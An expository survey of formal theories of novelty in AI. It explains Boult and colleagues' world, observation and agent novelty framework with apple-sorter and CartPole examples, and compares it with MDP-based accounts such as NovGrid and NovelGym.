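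Rejecting every input on which the classifier has low confidence does not solve the problem. *Learning and the Unknown*, a 2019 survey, explains that a classifier can have low confidence on known inputs and high confidence on unknown ones. For example, it might have low confidence on a blurred photograph that could show either a dog or a wolf, even though it was trained on both. It might also label a sharp photograph of a fox "dog" with 99% confidence, although its training data included no foxes.

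In *Towards Open World Recognition* (2014), Bendale and Boult also required the system to add the new classes to those it can recognise. Prijatelj, Grieggs and colleagues applied this to videos of people in *Human Activity Recognition in an Open World* (2022). A system that has never seen anyone ironing hair should first label such videos "unknown", then group them into a provisional class, which can get a proper name later.

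### World, observation and agent

Terrance Boult and Walter Scheirer, who both worked on the 2013 paper, also helped write a general framework during SAIL-ON, *Towards a Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty* (Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues, 2021). They and their coauthors wanted a definition that would work for image recognition, symbolic AI and reinforcement learning. A preprint, *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty*, had appeared in December 2020.

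The framework separates the world, what an agent can perceive of it, and the agent's internal state. For example, a machine on a packing line might photograph apples and send each one to a sales crate or the bin.

The world state w contains whatever is relevant to the task, such as an apple's size, colour and any rot inside. A perceptual operator turns w into an observation, x = obs(w). It has the same role as the observation function in a partially observable MDP, and it covers the sensors and any processing outside the agent. In the apple example, the operator is the camera, which cannot show the inside of an apple.

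The agent has an internal state s. Its state recognition function takes the new observation and the previous internal state and returns a new internal state and an action:

f(xₜ, sₜ₋₁) = (sₜ, aₜ)

Some internal states may mean "this is novel". For a classifier, the action is the class it outputs. In interactive tasks, the action leads to a new world state through a transition function, which can be an MDP's.

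Novelty also depends on the world states experienced so far, which the framework records as Eₜ = {w₁, …, wₜ}. Boult and colleagues call this record the experience tensor. It is external to the agent, so an apple the agent has forgotten still counts as experienced. Prijatelj, Grieggs and colleagues allow the record of observations to have a limited capacity in real applications, in which case a forgotten input becomes novel again when it returns.

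### The test for novelty

A dissimilarity function measures how different two states are with respect to the task, as a non-negative number. One function, D_w, has threshold δ_w and compares states of the world. Another, D_o, has threshold δ_o and compares what the agent can observe of those states. The functions need not be symmetric or obey the other rules of a distance, partly because human judgements of similarity do not. Two different states can have a dissimilarity of zero if the difference is irrelevant to the task.

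A world state w′ is a world novelty at time t if its dissimilarity to every experienced state exceeds the threshold:

min D_w(w, w′) > δ_w, taking the minimum over all w in Eₜ₋₁

Suppose the sorting machine has handled apples 6, 7 and 8 cm wide, the dissimilarity is the difference in width, and the threshold is 1.5 cm. A 9 cm apple is not novel, because it is only 1 cm wider than the nearest earlier one, but a 15 cm melon is novel, because it is at least 7 cm wider than every earlier item. The preprint used Eₜ instead of Eₜ₋₁. Under that definition, the current state could never have been novel, because Eₜ already includes it and a state normally has zero dissimilarity to itself.

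An observation novelty is defined by the same test, with D_o and δ_o in place of D_w and δ_w. The comparison can use the whole record, so it can account for changes in how often things occur or how one state follows another. An agent novelty occurs when the agent's recognition function cannot match the observation to any of its internal states, or matches it to a special state for novel inputs. If the agent confidently calls the melon an apple, there is no agent novelty.

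Only an oracle, someone with access to the true states and the full record, can apply the test for world novelty. Knowing D_o would help an agent, but in practice the agent has to approximate it.

What counts as novel depends on the choice of functions and thresholds. With a threshold of 8 cm, the melon would be an ordinary item. Boult and colleagues therefore describe a framework for theories of novelty, with infinitely many possible theories for any task. The framework can be used to judge whether a state is novel but not to generate novel states, and they contend that any theory built on generating changes must be incomplete.

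### Types of novelty

The three judgements can disagree, and Boult and colleagues name the main combinations. The examples below continue the case of the apple sorter.

| Type | World novelty | Observation novelty | Agent novelty | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | Yes | Yes | Yes | The machine reports a melon as unknown |
| Imperceptible | Yes | No | Either | An apple has a new disease that shows only on the inside |
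| Faux | No | At least one of these two | At least one of these two | A transmission error distorts the picture of an ordinary apple |
| Ignored | At least one of these two | At least one of these two | No | The machine treats a melon as a large apple |

A case can have more than one label. If the machine does not react to the diseased apple, the novelty is both imperceptible and ignored. If it happens to flag the apple, Prijatelj, Grieggs and colleagues call the novelty unverifiable, because nothing the sensors recorded could confirm it.

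Whether a change is a faux novelty depends on how one describes the sensors. The 2021 version includes the condition of the hardware in the world state, so a cracked lens is a faux novelty only if D_w ignores the state of the camera. In the preprint, the perceptual operator can change over time.

None of these types shows whether a novelty matters, so the framework adds regret, a score for how bad an action was. World regret is based on the true state, while observation regret is based only on what was observable and should be defined relative to an oracle or the best agent working from the same observations. A third kind, agent regret, can be higher than observation regret if the agent is not optimal.

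A managed novelty is a world novelty with very little agent regret, such as a new variety of apple that the machine sorts correctly. In the framework's summary table, the label instead applies when world and observation regret are both low, even if there is no world novelty.

Boult and colleagues define nuisance novelty as "a novelty for which the world regret and the observation regret significantly disagree". Suppose the machine sends the diseased apple to be sold. The apple belonged in the bin, so the world regret is high. But no agent could have made a better choice from the photograph, so the observation regret is zero. An evaluator who counted this as an ordinary mistake would blame the agent for a limitation of its camera, so Boult and colleagues advise evaluators to avoid such cases or allow for them in scoring.

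### CartPole as a worked example

Boult and colleagues apply these definitions to CartPole, in which an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. The full world state contains these quantities:

| Quantity | Normal value | Observed? |
|---|---|---|
| Gravity | 9.8 | No |
| Mass of the cart | 1.0 | No |
| Mass of the pole per unit of length | 0.1 | No |
| Length of the pole | 1.0 | No |
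| Strength of a push | 10 | No |
| Constant horizontal force on the cart | 0 | No |
| Limits on cart position and pole angle | ±2.4 and ±12° | No |
| Time between updates | 0.02 seconds | No |
| Cart position and velocity | Vary during the run | Yes |
| Pole angle and angular velocity | Vary during the run | Yes |

The simulation also has a hidden start time. Each of the four observed quantities starts at a random value between −0.05 and 0.05.

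If dissimilarity were measured as the ordinary (Euclidean) distance between two lists of these values, it would depend on the units. A 1% rise in gravity is a difference of 0.098 in metres per second squared but 9.8 in centimetres per second squared. Two runs with identical physics would also seem different if the pole started at different angles.

The framework's CartPole formula instead compares what two worlds do next, from the same observed state and after the same action. Write w[x] for world w with its four observed quantities set to x and its hidden ones left alone, and next(w, a) for the world state that follows action a. Then

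D_o(w, w′) = E ‖obs(next(w[x], a\*)) − obs(next(w′[x], a\*))‖²

One calculates it as follows:

1. Take an agent that is optimal in w and let it act in w′.
2. At each step, note the observed state x and the agent's action a\*.
3. Work out the next observed state from x and a\* under the physics of w, and again under the physics of w′.
4. Square the difference between them, and average over all steps and starting positions.

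Suppose the cart is at rest with the pole upright, and w′ differs from w only in the strength of a push, which is 12 instead of 10. In the usual simulation, one push to the right gives the cart a velocity of 0.195 in w and 0.234 in w′. The pole's angular velocity becomes −0.293 in w and −0.351 in w′. The squared differences add up to about 0.005, so this step contributes that amount to the average. Two states from the same world always have a dissimilarity of zero.

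The measure is the average prediction error of an agent that expects world w but is in w′. It is asymmetric because exchanging the two worlds changes which agent chooses the actions and which states it passes through. For example, if w′ has a horizontal force too strong to resist, the pole soon falls and the average covers only a few steps. If the worlds are exchanged, the average covers the states that an agent prepared for the force would reach in a world without it.

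World dissimilarity uses the same formula without the perceptual operator. It therefore includes the differences between the hidden quantities themselves, so it again depends on units.

Regret is the extra loss from the agent's action compared with the optimal one:

R_o(x, a) = loss(x, a) − loss(x, a\*)

Here a\* must be the best action in the agent's current world. Boult and colleagues also use a\* for the action of the agent that was optimal in the old world. Taken literally, this would make that agent's regret zero after every change. The loss is 1 if the pole or the cart goes beyond its limit, and 0 otherwise. If the loss covers only the next step, a push that makes a fall unavoidable half a second later has no regret when the agent makes it.

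World and observation regret are equal in CartPole because no hidden moving object interferes. They could differ if an invisible pendulum sometimes hit the pole.

### Why wrong physics often did no harm

The experiments used a near-optimal agent that does not learn. It has its own copy of the physics, with values such as gravity fixed at what they were before the change. At each step, it simulates one push in each direction and chooses the one that brings the pole closer to upright. Its score is the absolute value of

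pole angle + 0.005 × angular velocity

and lower is better. The cart's position and velocity have no effect on it.

Boult and colleagues estimated dissimilarity from 20 random starting states. It rose steadily as the true strength of a push, or the horizontal force on the cart, moved away from the value the agent assumed. To their surprise, moderate changes to gravity, pole length or push strength did not reduce performance. A horizontal force did, and performance fell further as the gap between the real force and the assumed one grew.

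The scoring rule largely accounts for this. The pole's acceleration depends linearly on the force on the cart, so pushes to the left and right shift the sum by equal amounts in opposite directions. The better push, whatever its strength, is the one that opposes the sign the sum would have with no push. An agent that assumes a strength of 10 therefore chooses the same actions as one that assumes 15. Gravity affects how fast the pole falls but not which way. When the pole leans by 0.05 radians, doubling gravity changes the predicted sum by less than 0.0001, far too little to reverse its sign.

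A horizontal force affects which action is correct. If a force of 5 acts to the right, a push to the right has a total effect of 15 and a push to the left only 5, but the agent expects 10 either way, so it pushes left less often than it should.

A very weak push cannot counter gravity, a very strong one throws the pole past its limit at once, and no push can overcome a horizontal force above 10. In these extreme cases, performance collapses but regret is low, because even the best possible agent fails.

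A change in push strength is thus a world novelty and an observation novelty, but it causes no regret. It is managed whether or not the agent detects it, and also ignored if the agent doesn't. A change to a second, invisible cart that never touches the first would be imperceptible. It would also be a nuisance novelty if the task required the agent to report it.

The experiment is good evidence that prediction error and lost performance do not always occur together, which justifies measuring dissimilarity and regret separately. But it is only weak evidence that other agents would tolerate the same changes, because this agent chooses between only two actions, looks one step ahead and has the correct equations except for a few values. A neural network that has learned a policy from experience has no such equations. In the NS-Gym experiments with a heavier pole, such a network did far worse than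 a planner with an outdated model.

Boult and colleagues also use the framework to predict that novelties will be harder to handle when world and observation dissimilarity disagree. The CartPole results don't test this prediction, because both dissimilarities were above zero for every change.

### Thresholds and a new meaning for nuisance novelty

Boult, Windesheim and colleagues (2022), in *Weibull-Open-World (WOW) Multi-Type Novelty Detection in CartPole3D*, note that the framework offered no way to choose the thresholds and ignored random variation. Their three-dimensional version of CartPole includes balls that move independently and can hit the cart. The agent tracks 64 measurements, such as the speeds of objects and the errors in its own predictions. It observes 3,000 runs in the normal world and fits a curve to the 100 most extreme values of each measurement. The curve gives the probability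 that a later value is too extreme to be normal. The agent combines these probabilities across measurements and over time before reporting a novelty.

A separate team designed the changes and kept them secret. Each row of the table covers 90 runs, and "unaffected" means the agent's performance was statistically normal.

| What changed | Detected | Unaffected |
|---|---|---|
| The balls, for example their number or size | 100% | 93% |
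| The balls' behaviour, for example attacking the cart | 100% | 46% |
| Relations, for example a tilted floor | 3% | 99% |
| Interactions between objects | 1% | 98% |

There were no false alarms. When the researchers replaced the fitted curves with normal distributions, false alarms occurred in 28% of trials with changed balls and 23% of trials with changed behaviour. Fitting the extremes separately is the better way to set a threshold in this environment.

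Detecting novelty didn't guarantee good control. After the balls' behaviour changed, the agent kept the pole up 47% of the time, compared with 48% for a network that did not try to detect novelty. Holder and colleagues similarly report that across SAIL-ON, how well agents performed after a change did not directly depend on how accurately they detected it, and that some agents that never adapted were still resilient.

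Boult, Windesheim and colleagues also replaced the definition of nuisance novelty with a statistical one. A change is a nuisance if the agent's task performance stays within two standard deviations of normal while world regret does not. This definition compares world regret with agent regret instead of observation regret. World regret in this study can include a failure to report the change, so a harmless change becomes a nuisance novelty when the agent misses it. The abstract's claim that the agent detected nearly all non-nuisance novelties is therefore partly true by definition.

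*Handwriting Recognition with Novelty* (2021) applies the framework to new characters, writers and backgrounds, and keeps the original comparison of world and observation regret. Prijatelj, Grieggs and colleagues instead use "nuisance novelty" for anything new that is irrelevant to the task. In their example, the system should still recognise dancing when the dancer's shirt is a colour that the system has never seen.

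These definitions classify some real cases differently. If the system recognises the dance, world and observation regret are both zero, so the shirt is not a nuisance novelty in the original sense. The diseased apple is a nuisance novelty in that sense, even though the disease is highly relevant to sorting apples. Detection rates for "nuisance novelties" are therefore not comparable between papers that define the term differently.

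*A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty*, a book edited by Boult and Scheirer (2024), extends the framework to six domains: two-dimensional CartPole, three-dimensional CartPole, image classification, handwriting, text and Monopoly. Each domain has its own dissimilarity and regret functions.

### From three spaces to one

Prijatelj, Ireland and Scheirer (2025), in *Identifying Information from Observations with Uncertainty and Novelty*, reduce the world, observation and agent spaces to a single kind of space, and a model can have any number of them. Each space consists of a set of possible states, a measure of dissimilarity, and a sequence of past observations. Transition functions connect one space to another. The simplest system has two spaces, one for the world and one for a predictor that observes it perfectly. A model with several sensors could give each sensor its own space.

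Novelty then depends on an indicator function:

1(Xₜ, x) = 1 if x is in the known set Xₜ, and 0 if it is not

An event is novel if it falls outside the known set, which comes from past observations and any prior knowledge. The earlier test is the special case where the known set contains every state within δ of some experienced state, so the indicator is 0 exactly when the smallest dissimilarity exceeds δ. For the apple sorter, the known set would run from 4.5 to 9.5 cm.

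In mathematics, a measure assigns a size to a set, whereas the earlier dissimilarity functions compare two states. Anyone using the general version still has to specify how to compare states. The three parts also exclude regret, so one can use the general space to determine whether something is novel, but not whether the novelty is managed or a nuisance.

The main advance is that the known set can contain hypotheses as well as events. Suppose an agent believes that either a yellow or a blue key opens a door, and that the lock never jams. If both keys fail, all of its hypotheses are false, so it knows that the truth lies outside its set, even though it has seen closed doors before. An agent that only shifted belief between yellow and blue could not reach this conclusion.

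Prijatelj, Ireland and Scheirer define sample complexity as the number of observations needed to verify one of the hypotheses or falsify them all. In this example it is at most two. If locks sometimes jam, no finite number of failures rules out a key with certainty, so the agent has to accept a chosen probability of being wrong.

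## How far do changes to decision processes fit the classification-derived theory?

The framework of Boult and colleagues allows an agent's world to follow a Markov decision process (MDP), so the two accounts of novelty overlap by design. The framework compares a state of the world with earlier states, whereas the MDP account compares one process with another, a difference that hardly matters in classification.

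### Classification as a decision process

One can write a classifier's work as an MDP. The state s is an input together with its true class, and the classifier sees only the input. The actions are the labels. The reward is 1 for the right label and 0 for a wrong one, and the next input does not depend on the label just given:

P(s′ | s, a) = p(s′)

Boult and colleagues likewise treat the reported class as the action. Because the reported class doesn't affect later inputs, the best policy is to choose the most likely class each time, whatever the discount factor.

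Suppose a classifier can tell dogs from wolves perfectly, and then foxes begin to appear in a fifth of the photographs. The fox photographs are new states in the process, and neither label is right for them. The best achievable accuracy falls from 100% to 80%, but the classifier's regret on each fox is zero, because neither label would have earned a reward. In open-set recognition, the classifier can also use the label "unknown" and earns a reward for applying it to foxes, so calling a fox a dog has a regret of 1. Open-world recognition later adds the label "fox", which changes the action set.

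Other parts of this process can change too. If wolves go from a tenth of the photographs to half, p changes even though every photograph is of a familiar kind. Boult and colleagues count such a shift as a world novelty if the description of the world includes how often things occur. If somebody relabels wolfdogs from "dogs" to "wolves", R changes while the photographs look the same. A new class, however, normally brings unfamiliar inputs, so a test on one input at a time can detect it.

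### Matching the parts

The table applies the framework's three judgements to each part of a decision process.

| What changes | World novelty | Observation novelty | Agent novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| States: a lever appears in the room | Yes, if it differs enough from everything experienced | Yes, if the sensors show it | If the agent cannot match it to anything it knows |
| Transitions: the lock takes another key | Only if the world state includes the rule, or the test compares more than single states | Only across consecutive observations | If the agent predicts outcomes and registers the error |
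| Actions: "drop" gains a use | As for transitions | Only after the agent tries it | As for transitions |
| Rewards: the goal moves | Only if the world state records the goal | Only if the agent can see the goal or its rewards | If the agent keeps track of its rewards |
| Observation function: the camera clouds over | Only if the test counts the camera's condition | Yes, if the pictures differ enough | If the picture matches nothing known |
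| Starting states: runs begin in another corner more often | Only if the world state includes frequencies | Only over many runs | If the agent keeps count |

Changes to the reward function fit the theory worst. The framework defines dissimilarity and regret for a given task, so changing the reward function replaces the theory of novelty with a different one. The change counts as a novelty within the original theory only if someone has recorded the goal as part of the world.

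Balloch describes NovGrid's classification as specifying the framework's world novelties for sequential decisions, because all of NovGrid's changes are to the environment. The changes do occur there, but most of them alter rules and add no objects, so they are world novelties only if the world state includes the rules. Balloch also notes that an agent cannot directly observe changes such as the new lock or the safe lava, and has to experience them. In the framework's terms, the world novelty comes first, and an observation novelty follows only if the agent acts in a way that reveals it.

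### Familiar states, new dynamics

Suppose the key-and-door room changes so that the blue key opens the door and the yellow one doesn't. Suppose also that during training the agent tried both keys, and sometimes opened the door with the yellow key and then carried the blue one through. Its record then already contains every combination of position, keys and door that it can meet after the change. If the world state consists of those three things, the smallest dissimilarity is always zero, so the test for world novelty detects no change.

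The novelty is in the transitions between states. The agent has often stood at the closed door with the yellow key, but trying the lock always used to open the door and now leaves it closed.

If the agent had never carried the blue key through the door, the one new state would be the door open with only the blue key in hand. But the agent reaches that state by opening the door with the blue key, and by then it has already found the solution. So an agent stuck at the door with the yellow key would never trigger the test.

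Dannenhauer and colleagues present this as a fundamental difference between the two accounts, since in their own, novelty can exist without any change to the sets of states and observations. Boult and colleagues had partly anticipated the problem. They write that their definition of observation novelty permits "reasoning about consecutive states to detect novelty in dynamics", because it uses the whole record of experience. But their formula compares the present state with one earlier state at a time, so anyone applying it has to build the dynamics into the states or the dissimilarity function.

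### Three ways to include the dynamics

One fix is to count hidden parameters as part of the world state. CartPole's world state already contains gravity and the strength of a push, neither of which the agent observes. In the room, the state would include k, the colour of the key that fits, so the same position would be a different state when k = blue than when k = yellow.

This repair works only for parameters that somebody has thought to list. If the door now opened with a lever, no value of k would describe the change. The repair also makes novelty brief. Under the CartPole measure, two states from the same world have zero dissimilarity, so once the first state after the change is recorded, every later state in M′ matches it. The new lock is therefore novel at the first step of the first run, before the agent has reached the door, and familiar from the second step onwards. An evaluator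 could use this to identify when the change happened, but not how long the agent remained unprepared for it.

Comparing transitions avoids both problems. The test then applies to a state, an action and the next state together, so the first failed attempt with the yellow key is new. The agent of Muhammad and colleagues does this by predicting the result of each action and comparing the prediction with what it senses. In a deterministic environment, a mismatch shows that the agent lacks some knowledge, and possibly that something is novel. In a random environment, a mismatch may only mean that the agent has a poor estimate of the transition function.

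*Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues, 2023) applies the same idea to learned models. It defines novelty as a sudden change in visual properties or state transitions, and scores it by how far the states the model predicts differ from those the agent observes. It reports outperforming existing detection methods in MiniGrid, Atari games and simulated control tasks. *Changepoint-Aware World Models* (2026) adds a recovery method. When the agent detects a shift, it discards old experience but keeps the part of its network that encodes observations, so the model can fit the new dynamics. Boult and colleagues, by contrast, keep all experience on record. That suits an evaluator, but an agent that keeps training on outcomes from M will keep predicting those outcomes after the change.

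A single transition is weak evidence when outcomes are random. If the door had always jammed on one attempt in ten, the record would already contain many failures with the yellow key, and only a change in their frequency would be new.

The remaining repair is to compare whole processes. Prijatelj and colleagues, in their 2025 work on hypothesis sets, ask whether an observed sequence is typical of any process that a predictor is considering. They judge this by the sequence's probability, which can be expressed as surprise, the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability. If a door jams on one attempt in ten, the average surprise is 0.47 bits per attempt, or about 1.4 bits over three attempts. Three failures in a row have a surprise of about 10 bits. The agent can then reject the hypothesis that the door still has its old lock, with some chance of error. If it can also reject every other process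 in its set, the true process is one it had not considered.

Their definition of how many observations this takes assumes that each candidate process is stationary. A long record that spans a change fits neither M nor M′, so the agent must also work out where to split it. They also focus on a predictor whose outputs do not affect what it observes, which describes a classifier better than an agent choosing between keys.

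Clary's (2023) dissertation proposal, *Assessing Learned Representations under Open-World Novelty*, compares the processes themselves instead of the evidence for them. Clary defines a novelty as an intervention that replaces a value or a set in a causal model of the environment, and contrasts this definition with Boult and colleagues' emphasis on how novelty affects the agent. The new lock replaces one value, the colour of key that fits. Clary then asks which conclusions from the old world still hold. For instance, the agent can still correctly predict from old experience how many steps it takes to reach the door, but not what the yellow key will do there.

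Comparing processes is the best basis for a definition, because it covers both the fox and the new lock and does not depend on whether particular states recur. An agent never sees M or M′ directly, so it has to rely on single transitions or sequences of them.

### Balloch's domain and task

Balloch offers a more detailed translation, which starts from the theory of transfer learning. There, a learning problem has a domain (the possible inputs and how often they occur) and a task (the possible outputs and the probability of each one given the input). For the dogs and wolves, the photographs belong to the domain and the labels to the task. An agent in an MDP influences its own inputs, so Balloch redefines both terms:

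domain = {S, A, P}

task = {R, Π*}

Π* is the set of optimal solutions. Balloch argues that this covers the framework's definition of novelty and can also describe changes to the reward or to the way of solving the problem. The next table applies the split to six changes.

| Change | Domain | Task |
|---|---|---|
| The lock takes the blue key | Changed | Changed |
| The door needs no key | Changed | Changed |
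| A cupboard in an unused side room no longer opens | Changed | Same |
| The door jams on nine attempts in ten | Changed | Same |
| The agent now loses reward for making noise | Same | Changed |
| The camera clouds over | Same | Same |

The two halves are not independent, since the optimal solutions follow from S, A, P and R (and the discount factor). The new lock therefore changes the task, even though the agent must still reach the same goal for the same reward. In classification, by contrast, new photographs can arrive without changing the rule that connects photographs with labels. Balloch also says the agent's mission stays fixed, so "task" and "mission" must mean different things.

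The clouded camera changes neither half of the split, although Balloch treats an agent's sensors as part of the environment. The split has no observation function, so it cannot express the differences between world novelty and observation novelty that the framework was built to describe. The claim that the split covers the framework's definition is true only when the agent sees the full state. Adding the observation function to the domain would fix this.

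Including reward is a real extension, but including the solution method is more doubtful. If only the method changes, M and M′ are the same, and under Balloch's own definition a novelty is a change in the environment.

### Three meanings of "nuisance novelty"

Balloch's dissertation uses the split to interpret the framework's term "nuisance novelty" as a novelty that does not affect the optimal solution, and so is equivalent to a change in the domain alone. But in the framework itself, the term means that world and observation regret disagree. Goel and colleagues give a third definition in NovelGym, where a nuisance affects neither the agent's task nor its representation of the world.

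The next table shows how the three definitions apply to changes in the key-and-door room. In the last row, the room has two equally short routes to the goal, and a hidden pit blocks one of them at random in each run.

| Change | World and observation regret disagree | Optimal solution unaffected | Task and representation unaffected |
|---|---|---|---|
| The side-room cupboard no longer opens | No | Yes | Yes, unless the agent has a rule about the cupboard |
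| The door jams on nine attempts in ten | No | Yes | No |
| A hidden pit blocks one route | Yes, when the agent falls in | No | No |

The claimed equivalence fails in both directions. When the door jams, trying again is still the best response, so an agent that does so has zero world regret and zero observation regret. This makes the change a nuisance for Balloch but not for Boult and colleagues. The jam is still harmful, since the best value available from the start falls from 0.590 to 0.311. With the pit, an agent that knew the true state would take the other route, but no agent could choose better from what it can see. The regrets disagree and the optimal solution for the full state has changed, so the pit is a nuisance for Boult and colleagues but not for Balloch.

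Balloch's category is closer to what the framework calls a managed novelty, one that causes very little regret. If a change does not alter the set of optimal solutions, an agent that already had an optimal policy and keeps following it has no regret. The match is still inexact, because a change can add an optimal solution without causing regret. For example, if another equally short route opened, an agent that stayed on the old route would have no regret.

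The confusion could affect how people design tests. The framework advises evaluators to avoid nuisance novelties or allow for them, which is meant to keep agents from being penalized for missing what they cannot perceive. But changes to the domain alone are worth testing because, as Balloch points out, they can disrupt methods that react to any change without considering its impact. An evaluator who followed the framework's advice using Balloch's definition of nuisance novelty would leave out this useful test of overreaction.

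NovelGym's examples of nuisances do not fit its definition well. Of its twelve changes, Goel and colleagues label eight detrimental, one beneficial and three nuisances. In the three nuisances, traders are busy for part of the time, traders wander at random, or a wall with a doorway divides the room in two. A busy trader makes some trades fail, and NovelGym's hybrid agents start learning when an action fails, so this change can affect their task. The experiments covered five other changes, so no results show that these three are harmless. Goel and colleagues give a better example earlier in the paper, where the height of a lamp may be a new concept for a robot vacuum cleaner but makes no difference to cleaning the floor.

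### Experience or environments?

Muhammad and colleagues hold that novelty depends on the agent. An entity is novel to an agent that can neither remember encountering it nor derive it from existing knowledge. Suppose an agent knows that every key opens doors of the same colour. A green key and a green door would not be novel to it, even at first sight, because it could work out what they do. They would be novel if working this out required reasoning for far longer than is practical.

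Muhammad and colleagues' view of novelty is more subjective than the framework's, in which forgotten things still count as experienced. In their view, an agent that forms no memory of the green key finds it novel every time, regardless of what an observer expects.

Molineaux and colleagues accept that defining novelty relative to an agent shows how prepared that agent is for a new challenge, but object that it prevents comparisons between agents with different histories. They use "novelty" to mean a difference between two environments, and trace this usage to Wiggins's 2006 theory of creativity, in which a novel product is one that did not exist before. Goel and colleagues, who define novelty relative to the agent, reply that researchers comparing agents should control for differences in what the agents know and perceive.

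That reply works for classifiers because the next input does not depend on the last label, so a tester can give every classifier the same training photographs. In an MDP, an agent's actions affect what it sees, so two agents can spend a million steps in the same room and gather different experience. One may have tried the blue key thousands of times and the other never. A tester could control for this by training both on the same recorded data, but that would rule out agents that learn by exploring. For interactive tests, it is better to hold the pair of environments fixed and record what each agent had experienced.

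The accounts also differ on time. In the framework, a state is novel at a particular moment and may be familiar at the next. Even an unchanging, long-familiar scene can become an observation novelty if a transmission fault corrupts the picture of it. For Dannenhauer and colleagues, the difference between two environments is not tied to a particular moment.

These positions are compatible if one separates the difference between the old and new locks, which is constant, from the events that follow the change. Suppose the lock changes between two runs, and the agent first encounters the change on its fourth action of the next run, when it tries the yellow key. If the door used to jam occasionally, the agent may need three failures before it concludes that the lock is different. An evaluation should therefore distinguish when the change occurs, when the agent encounters it and when the agent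 detects it.

### Can a list of changes be open?

Boult and colleagues object to theories that generate novelties, such as Langley's, on the grounds that any set of worlds one can enumerate is by definition a closed world. They compare their own framework to defining a shape by an equation f(x, y) = 0, which lets anyone check whether a point is on the shape without a procedure for drawing it.

Dannenhauer and colleagues respond that nobody could realistically list every transformation of an environment, so the space their generator samples will contain novelty. Molineaux and colleagues say their system provides infinitely many novelties that no expert has written by hand. Neither point answers the objection as stated, because an infinite set can still be enumerable, as the whole numbers are.

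The objection also applies to the framework itself, though less directly. Its world state is a fixed-length list of real numbers. The possible states cannot be enumerated, but a list with an entry for the colour of a key still has no entry for a lever. Boult and colleagues concede in their preprint that the world may change in ways that fall outside everyone's assumptions, including those of the oracle that judges novelty. In that case, one can no longer assume that the transition function gives the next state. Any formal description, whether used to generate changes or to recognise them, leaves out what its vocabulary cannot express.

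A test of adaptation needs changes that the agent's designers could not prepare for, which is a weaker requirement than an open world. A random draw from more than a million variants is much harder to prepare for than a published list of eleven, even if both sets are closed. This advantage would shrink if designers trained their agents on the generator's output, because the agents would become familiar with its kinds of edit.

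### How the policy decides what an agent meets

NovelGym's hybrid agents ignored the chest of materials because their old plan still worked, so Goel and colleagues did not count the chest as a novelty for them. This conflicts with the researchers' own definition, under which anything an agent has neither experienced nor been able to derive is novel for it. The hybrid agents had never encountered the chest, and they could not have derived its contents from their description of the task.

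The framework describes the case better. The chest is a world novelty, and it becomes an observation novelty once the agent's sensors register it. It is also an ignored novelty because the agent does not treat it as new, and so misses a much shorter solution.

The unlocked door is a harder case than the chest because the agent may have nothing to observe. Let C be the set of state–action pairs whose outcomes or rewards differ between M and M′. For an unlocked door that looks the same as before, C contains only attempts to open it without the yellow key. If the starting state and the sensors are unchanged, and the agent's policy never leads to a pair in C, then every complete run has the same probability in M′ as in M, so no detector can find the change from that agent's experience, however much data it has.

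The CartPole measure, the prediction error of an agent prepared for the old world, gives the same result in the room. If the lock changes, such an agent makes three ordinary moves and then fails at the door until the run ends, so in a ten-step run the observations from the two worlds differ on seven steps. If the door is unlocked instead, the agent still fetches the yellow key as usual and the observations never differ, so observation dissimilarity is zero. Boult and colleagues note that any reference agent can be used if nobody can build an optimal one, but the measured dissimilarity then depends on the evaluator's choice.

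An agent that explores will eventually find that the door is unlocked. If it has a 1% chance in each run of trying the door before fetching a key, it needs about 300 runs for a 95% chance of finding out. By contrast, the classifier in the earlier example receives the same photographs whatever labels it gives. If a fifth of them show foxes, it has a 99% chance of receiving at least one of these within 21 photographs.

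Dannenhauer and colleagues' test of noticeability doesn't capture this difference, because it requires only that some policy would reveal the change. The unlocked door is noticeable in their sense, since a policy that goes straight to the door would reveal it. Whether a particular agent will notice depends on the policy it follows.

### One description for both accounts

In Dannenhauer and colleagues' triple of two environments and an agent, the agent is only a set of sensors and possible actions. A fuller triple would be

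(M, M′, α)

where M and M′ include their observation functions, and α includes the agent's record of experience as well as its way of choosing actions.

Determining agent novelty requires both the record and the policy. Two agents may have the same policy of fetching the yellow key, although only one has trained with a blue lock. Two others may have identical records but later explore at different rates. Even together, the record and the policy are not enough, because an agent that detects a change and carries on may act exactly like one that detects nothing. So α also needs the framework's recognition function, which returns an internal state along with each action.

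| Judgement | What one compares | Parts needed |
|---|---|---|
| Environment transformation | The old process with the new one | M and M′ |
| Novelty in Balloch's sense | The new process with every process the agent has met, plus how suddenly and predictably the change came | M, M′, the record and the timing of the change |
| World novelty | The present state, or the process behind it, with the record | M′ and the record |
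| Observation novelty | What the agent can observe in M′ with what it could observe before | M′, the record and, for a policy-based measure, a policy |
| Agent novelty | The agent's internal state with its known ones | The recognition function and the observation |
| Regret | The reward the agent earns in M′ with the best it could earn | M′ and the policy |

The framework still requires choosing a dissimilarity function and a threshold. M and M′ can also be chosen in more than one way, because people can describe the same world differently. Molineaux and colleagues report that an earlier scheme, based on partially observable MDPs, left less room for such differences than their own language does. The earlier scheme compared only the starting and final environments, not the edits between them, but they found it harder to verify.

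The triple can express both accounts, but they still classify some cases differently. Suppose one item in a million on the apple-sorting line has always been a melon, and the machine now encounters its first. The process has not changed, so M = M′. For Boult and colleagues, the melon is a world novelty because it differs enough from everything in the record, but in the MDP account it is only an outlier. The new lock can produce the opposite disagreement, in which the process has changed but no state is unfamiliar.

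If only one melon arrives, the machine should set it aside and go on sorting apples as before. If melons start to arrive every minute, it needs a new policy. The first melon looks the same in both cases, so the machine can tell them apart only by observing what arrives next.
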